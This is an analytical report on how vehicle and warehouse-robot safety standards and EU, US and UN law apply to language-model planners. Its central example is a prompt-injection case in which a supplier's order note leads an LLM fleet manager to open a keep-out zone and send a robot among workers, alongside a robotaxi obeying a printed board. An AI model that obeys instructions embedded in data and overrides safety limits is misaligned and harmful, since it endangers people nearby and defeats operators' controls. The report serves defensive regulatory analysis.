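In the meantime, crash reporting and recalls are the main federal controls. Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report the most serious ones. The order would require a report if the taxi hit somebody, but not if it entered the crossing and the two people jumped clear, although both events would give an investigator nearly the same warning. The reports concern the crash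 itself, so the words on a board might go unrecorded unless the company mentioned them.

Manufacturers must recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and past recalls show that the defect need not be a broken part. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll slowly through stop signs. The first recall concerned a security weakness, and the second concerned software that broke a traffic rule by design. A planner that obeys instructions on printed boards has both problems, so NHTSA could probably treat it as a defect without a new law.

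Recall law depends on the risk, not on whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a limitation, so it avoids the argument about categories that divides the ISO standards. But a recall can happen only after somebody finds the problem on the road, and until then no federal rule requires the manufacturer to look for it.

### Emergency-braking rules

Rules on automatic emergency braking may do more to protect pedestrians than any of the documents about AI, even though they do not mention instructions. EU law already requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians. A US standard, FMVSS 127, will require automatic braking in light vehicles, though NHTSA plans to change the standard's first compliance date and tests, according to the law firm Sidley. A UN group that met in Tokyo in November 2026 made night-time pedestrian tests a priority and expects a new version of the UN rules to take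 effect in September 2028.

The tests show that the brake works when a car approaches a dummy, but not that the planner cannot interfere with it. UN rules let a driver override the brake with a clear action such as pressing the accelerator hard. If the planner can send the same signal, an instruction to keep going could cancel the braking when it is needed. As with other monitors, the planner therefore has to be denied access to the override, and a car without pedals should not have an override.

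### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary | Language input or prompt injection by name? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Voluntary | No | Hazard ratings, hardware failure rates, software reviews and tests |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary | Not in its scope statement | Analysis of triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse, with tests |
| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Voluntary, but manufacturers use it to comply with Regulation 155 | No | Threat analysis, attack tests and a cybersecurity case |
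| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary | Not in its scope statement | Evidence about the AI component that supports a safety claim |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Voluntary | Not in its scope statement | Design, testing and monitoring evidence for Levels 3 and 4 |
| UL 4600, third edition | Voluntary | Not by name | A safety case and an independent assessment |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | No, but it includes "any other relevant risk" | A certified management system, risk assessment, tests and annual reports |
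| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where countries apply it | No | Software records and an assessment of each update |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | No | Tests of lane keeping, collision avoidance and handover to the driver |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding once in force, expected in January 2027 | No technology singled out | A safety management system, safety case, three kinds of testing, and monitoring |
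| Global Technical Regulation 26 | A template until a country adopts it | No technology singled out | Much the same as Regulation 185 |
| China's cybersecurity standard, GB 44495 | Binding | No | An examination of processes and technical tests |
| China's Level 2 standard (2025 draft) | Mandatory once in force | Not a stated aim | Driving tests and checks on driver attention |
| China's Level 3 and 4 standard | Mandatory once in force | Not in the published outline | Standardised test scenarios, with user training and information |
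| US crash-reporting order | Binding | No | Reports after certain crashes |
| US recall law | Binding | No | None before sale; a report and a remedy once a defect is known |
| NHTSA guidance, in preparation | Voluntary | Not among the proposed chapter titles | Possibly a safety case and a safety management system |

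## Standards and law for warehouse robots

A warehouse receives a supplier's order record with a free-text note that routes the pallet through the packing area. People work there on foot, and the robots' map marks it as a keep-out zone. The warehouse uses certified mobile robots, but it has added a language model to the fleet manager and allowed the model to edit the map. The model treats the note as part of the job and opens the zone, and a loaded robot drives in among the packers, even though its scanner and brakes work and nobody has broken into a computer.

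Most standards for warehouse robots cover whether a robot stops for packers once it is in the area where they work. They leave to a risk assessment the question of whether a natural-language instruction should be able to send it there. EU law will come closer to addressing that question from January 2027.

### The robot standards

ISO 3691-4:2023 is the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most robots that carry goods around a warehouse. It lists the truck's safety functions and how reliable each must be. The list includes detecting people in the truck's path but not choosing its destination. A robot sent among packers therefore meets the requirements for those functions as long as it stops for them.

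But the standard also covers the floor. Before the trucks run, somebody has to measure clearances, assign each area a zone type and add the barriers or markings that type needs. Nobody did this for the packing area, because robots were never supposed to go there. A bench may stand 300 mm from the robot's path, leaving a packer no room to step aside. Under ISO 3691-4, the warehouse is running a truck in an unprepared area. The standard gives developers little help in preventing a note from sending a robot there.

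The American R15.08 series, from the Association for Advancing Automation, divides its requirements by role. Part 1 (2020) is for the manufacturer of an industrial mobile robot, and part 2 (2023) is for the integrator, who fits robots into a particular site. The plan for the series also includes a part for users. This division suits robots with an added language model, because the integrator has to assess the whole application, including software the manufacturer never saw. The series also covers mobile robots with arms, which ISO 3691-4 largely leaves to other standards.

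ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robot arms, including arms mounted on mobile bases. It does not apply to a pallet robot without an arm. The 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, added cybersecurity. Manufacturers and integrators must assess whether a security threat could create a safety risk and, if so, protect against it. This rule is useful for an arm that takes instructions, but engineers usually look for unauthorised access, so they could miss the note, which the supplier was authorised to write.

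### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 (2023) is the standard behind the performance levels mentioned earlier. Each level covers a range of failure rates.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

An engineer finds the level a safety function needs by asking how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. The stop that protects the packers needs level d. A loaded robot can crush a leg, so the injury could be permanent, and people are in the packing area all day, but they can usually avoid a robot that moves at walking pace and flashes its lights.

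If people only rarely crossed the robot's path, the same method would give level c. So a safety function that is adequate for a storage aisle can be too weak for the packing area, and the note moves the robot from one to the other without changing any component. ISO 3691-4 avoids this problem for the detection of people by requiring level d, but the problem remains for equipment that a site adds, such as an interlocked gate.

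The engineer then has to show that the hardware reaches the required level. A single sensor and relay with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years fails dangerously about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is only level b. Adding a second channel, with each channel checking the other, can raise the system to level d, because the stop still works if one channel fails. The published failure rate for the MiR250's protective field is also within level d.

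### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Suppose the developer wants the planner's refusal to enter the packing area to count as a level d safety function. The computer that runs the model can fail at random, and the rates in the table mainly describe failures of that kind. The model doesn't wear out, but it follows the note because of something it learned, and it will probably follow the same note again. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure.

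Much like ISO 26262 for cars, ISO 13849-1 controls systematic failures by having engineers check code against written requirements. A reviewer can read the few lines of ordinary code that enforce "never enter the packing area during a shift", but cannot find that rule in a language model.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, presents the same obstacle. It grades reliability in four safety integrity levels, and level 2 covers the same failure rates as performance level d. The 2010 edition recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. This recommendation is narrow and older than language models, so it isn't a ban, but an assessor would want a very good reason for departing from it.

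ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, is more useful because it sorts AI by what it does and by how well engineers can verify it. For the class that is hardest to verify, existing standards are not enough, and nobody has identified other methods that would be. A language model that makes safety decisions probably belongs in that class. The report also separates AI inside a safety function from AI outside it that can still affect it indirectly, for example by making the safety function act more often. The warehouse's planner is in the second group because bad routes make the scanner intervene more often.

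Extra encounters between robots and people matter more for what a working scanner misses, such as feet, than for scanner hardware failures. The hardware's failure rate is per hour, and engineers already assume that somebody will soon step in front of a robot whose scanner has failed. If one close pass in 10,000 ends with a crushed foot, a note that causes 50 extra passes a day would cause an injury about every 200 days.

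ISO and IEC have been developing the report into a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical report cannot set requirements, so the specification matters to anyone who wants an AI safety function certified. For the packing area, a locked gate or a few lines of code would still cost less than a certified AI safety function.

### The note as a security problem

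IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It sets separate duties for product suppliers, integrators and the "asset owner", who is the warehouse operator here. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them. They then choose a security level, from 1 for protection against accidental or casual violations to 4 for protection against attackers with extensive resources.

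The supplier needed only an order form. Logins and encryption would not have stopped the note, because it came from a genuine supplier through the proper connection. The most relevant rule, in part 3-3, requires a control system to check the syntax and content of any input that directly affects what the system does. Software can easily check that a quantity is a number, but it has no comparable test for whether a sentence contains an instruction.

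The practical way to satisfy the rule is to keep free text out of the fleet manager. The order system could send the fleet manager only an item number, a quantity and a destination from a fixed list. A person could still read the note on a screen. The warehouse would lose some flexibility, since suppliers sometimes write useful notes such as "fragile, keep upright", but a fixed set of handling codes could replace most of them.

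As with ISO/SAE 21434, the counterpart standard for cars, the analysis may miss the note unless a security engineer lists the robot's route as something to protect.

### EU dates

Several EU laws apply to the warehouse, and most of their new duties have not started yet.

| Law or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Now, until 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act provisions that amend vehicle and other product laws | 27 July 2026 |
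| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the current directive. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, explains that the regulation applies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it. Dealers may keep selling products that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before the changeover.

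Manufacturers have tried to delay the cybersecurity provisions of the EU Machinery Regulation. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) raises concerns that companies and authorities will interpret some requirements differently. CECIMO represents machine-tool makers, and the federation for materials-handling equipment also signed. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the signatories wanted the provisions to apply from 11 December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act, and estimated that compliance would cost over a million euros for each platform design. They also pointed out that prEN 50742, a planned European standard on protection against corruption, was unfinished. Trade unions replied that the risks of remote access were not new.

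The EU changed the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 without granting the delay. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* still gives 20 January 2027 as the date from which new machines must identify their safety-related software and record changes to it.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

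Whether this covers the note depends on what protects the packing area. If the area's safety depends on the keep-out zone, the map is critical data, and that data is unprotected if the planner can edit it based only on what a supplier says. If a fence protects the area, the map is only a convenience. MiR's warning about keep-out zones supports the second reading for its robots, but the operator has to provide the fence.

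Another requirement fits the event better because it applies even if nobody breaks into a system. Control systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. After the published experiments on text in task descriptions, a manufacturer would find it hard to call such a note unforeseeable. A worker with a grudge may not be a "third party", but the regulation also requires that errors in control logic and foreseeable human errors don't lead to hazards. A robot that withstands the supplier's note and honest mistakes should therefore withstand most of what the worker could type.

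Stricter rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed for varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and the failure in the packing area was almost exactly a breach of those limits. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" in its list of terms. A planner whose weights stay fixed arguably doesn't evolve, though it arguably does if it stores notes in memory and acts on them the next week. Nobody knows which reading authorities will adopt, so a developer should assume that the stricter rules apply, and enforcing a movement space outside the model is good practice in either case.

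The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work inside an enclosed and protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. It must carry out its safety functions itself, even when it receives orders remotely. A supervisor's remote function may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and only when the supervisor can see the working area. A supervisor who types new routes into an assistant would therefore need to send them through a separate channel for ordinary jobs, with its own protection.

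The regulation also requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond appropriately to people, for example to their words and gestures, so closing every language channel is not a simple solution. A robot that obeys a shouted "stop" but does not accept a route from a stranger would meet both requirements.

For most warehouse robots, the manufacturer checks compliance itself, but an independent body must be involved if self-evolving machine learning ensures a safety function. A developer who relies on the model to protect the packers by refusing dangerous instructions may therefore need outside assessment, while one who relies on the scanner and a fence probably does not. This gives developers a sensible incentive to keep the model out of the safety functions, but if they do, no outsider has to examine the planner.

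### When the added layer is a substantial modification

Adding a language model can make the warehouse operator the legal manufacturer of its own robots. This happens if the addition is a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. The change must be made, physically or digitally, after the machine reaches the market or enters service, and the original manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

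The added layer clearly meets the first test, since software counts. The second test depends on what the robot's manufacturer foresaw. Many robots have a programming interface for outside software, but an interface for sending jobs doesn't show that the manufacturer foresaw a planner that edits maps at a supplier's request. The third test is also easy to meet here, because the layer brings robots into an area full of people.

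The last test usually decides whether a modification is substantial. It is substantial if the packing area now needs a gate wired into the robots' safety controller, but not if a plain steel fence is enough, because the fence leaves the controller unchanged. Operators of two warehouses with the same software and the same danger can therefore have different legal duties. An operator can't avoid these duties by leaving the gate out, because the test depends on what the change requires, and an authority could decide after an accident that it required the gate.

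Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine must assess the risks, produce the technical documents and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies. If the modification affects only some machines in a linked system, these duties apply only to those machines.

Monthly updates that the robot's manufacturer planned for its own planner are not substantial modifications, but the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover them. If the language-model layer uses a general-purpose model in the cloud, the model's provider could replace it overnight without the robot's manufacturer or the warehouse knowing. The contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice before a change.

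### Manufacturer, integrator or operator

The answer changes with who adds the layer and how.

| Situation | Who has the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| The robot's manufacturer sells it with its own language-model planner | The robot's manufacturer |
| An integrator buys robots, adds a planner that might affect compliance and resells them | The integrator |
| An integrator links robots, conveyors and a planner so that they work as one machine | The integrator, for the combined machine |
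| The operator adds a planner that is a substantial modification | The operator |
| The operator adds a planner that is not a substantial modification | The original manufacturer, for the robot as supplied |

The second row has a lower threshold than the fourth. A company that distributes robots becomes the manufacturer if it modifies them in a way that *might* affect compliance, whether or not they need new guards. An integrator who installs software on robots the warehouse already owns isn't distributing them, so the stricter definition in the fourth row probably applies. The integrator's duties could therefore depend on who bought the robot, even when the work is identical.

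The biggest gap is in the last row. The original manufacturer certified the robot without the planner, and the software vendor has not supplied a machine or a safety component. That leaves the operator, who must still assess the risks of work equipment as an employer under EU and national law, but probably knows the least about the model.

In the packing-area case, the operator should have put up a barrier, and the robot's manufacturer should have warned that the map wouldn't stop the robot. But the integrator connected supplier notes to a planner that could open closed zones, and was best placed to see the danger and remove it at little expense. A good contract would therefore require the integrator to list every source of text the planner reads, test hostile text from each source, and take responsibility for the results.

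### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from cameras to industrial software. It took effect in December 2024, its reporting duties began in September 2026, and its other duties apply from December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*. Those other duties include protecting commands and data from manipulation, limiting the points where an attacker could get into a product, and supplying security updates.

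The reporting duty is the part of the Act that already matters for the supplier's note. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A planner seems to have such a flaw if it opens closed zones because a supplier's note contains an order, even though the software runs as written. If the supplier wrote the note to cause harm, the planner's vendor should report the vulnerability. If the supplier meant well, nobody has exploited the flaw, and the duty probably doesn't arise.

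The Act regulates products on the market, so it generally does not cover a warehouse operator that builds the layer only for its own use. It also excludes cars approved under EU vehicle-safety law, which are subject to similar requirements under UN Regulation 155.

### The AI Act, for machines and for vehicles

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including a duty to make a system resilient against people who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. This is the closest EU law comes to describing an adversarial instruction. For a while, the high-risk rules seemed likely to apply directly to AI in machinery.

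In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's product list (Annex I) to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, a manufacturer should then need only one assessment instead of two.

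*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) calls the result a two-year limbo. It describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation partly fills this gap by requiring outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems and a one-year record of their safety decisions. But the regulation allows that record to be used only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, so Ståhl and Romani are right that the driver could not use it to find out why the brake failed.

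The new requirements may never apply to the warehouse's planner. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the July amendments, AI used solely for automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. The European Union added, however, that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does count. A planner arguably meets that description if it can send a robot to a dock with its scanner's field muted, but arguably not if its robots always have a working scanner. Even a planner that meets it may not be high-risk, because its robot needs outside assessment only if machine learning ensures a safety function. The Act would then cover the brake on the forklift in Ståhl and Romani's example but not the software that chose its route.

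Cars have been in Section B from the beginning, so the robotaxi from the previous section is in a similar position. The main difference is that the Commission must add the AI requirements for machinery by August 2028, but has no deadline to write rules for cars. When it does write new rules on AI safety components under vehicle law, it must take those requirements into account.

Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, including telling developers who build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. An integrator should ask for this information, though it is unlikely to cover warehouse order notes. The Act applies only in part today and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

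### Workplace safety in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and nobody has to certify a warehouse robot to a federal agency before selling it. The main duty falls on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This "general duty clause" applies where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard, and OSHA has none for robots.

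To enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards such as R15.08 and manufacturers' manuals can help prove both. A warehouse that relied on a keep-out zone after MiR had warned against it would struggle to argue that it didn't know of the hazard. It could argue more plausibly that employers don't yet recognise text in order records as a hazard, though that argument weakens with each published attack. OSHA could also avoid that dispute by citing the hazard as a heavy robot among people with no barrier, regardless of what sent it there.

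Under OSHA's rule on powered industrial trucks, a customer may not make changes that affect a truck's capacity or safe operation without the manufacturer's prior written approval. The rule dates from the era of driven forklifts, and whether it covers small mobile robots is arguable. Where it applies, it is much easier to use than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, because the warehouse operator has to ask the manufacturer before adding the planner. The manufacturer can then refuse map-editing rights.

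OSHA's policy for sites with several employers allows it to cite the company that created a hazard as well as the one whose workers were exposed. An integrator with staff in the warehouse could therefore be cited alongside the operator. A software vendor with no staff there is harder to cite, and an injured worker might have to sue it under state product-liability law.

An employer must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours. If the robot stops in front of the packers and nobody is hurt, the employer does not have to report the incident. The supplier's note could then work again at another warehouse that uses the same software.
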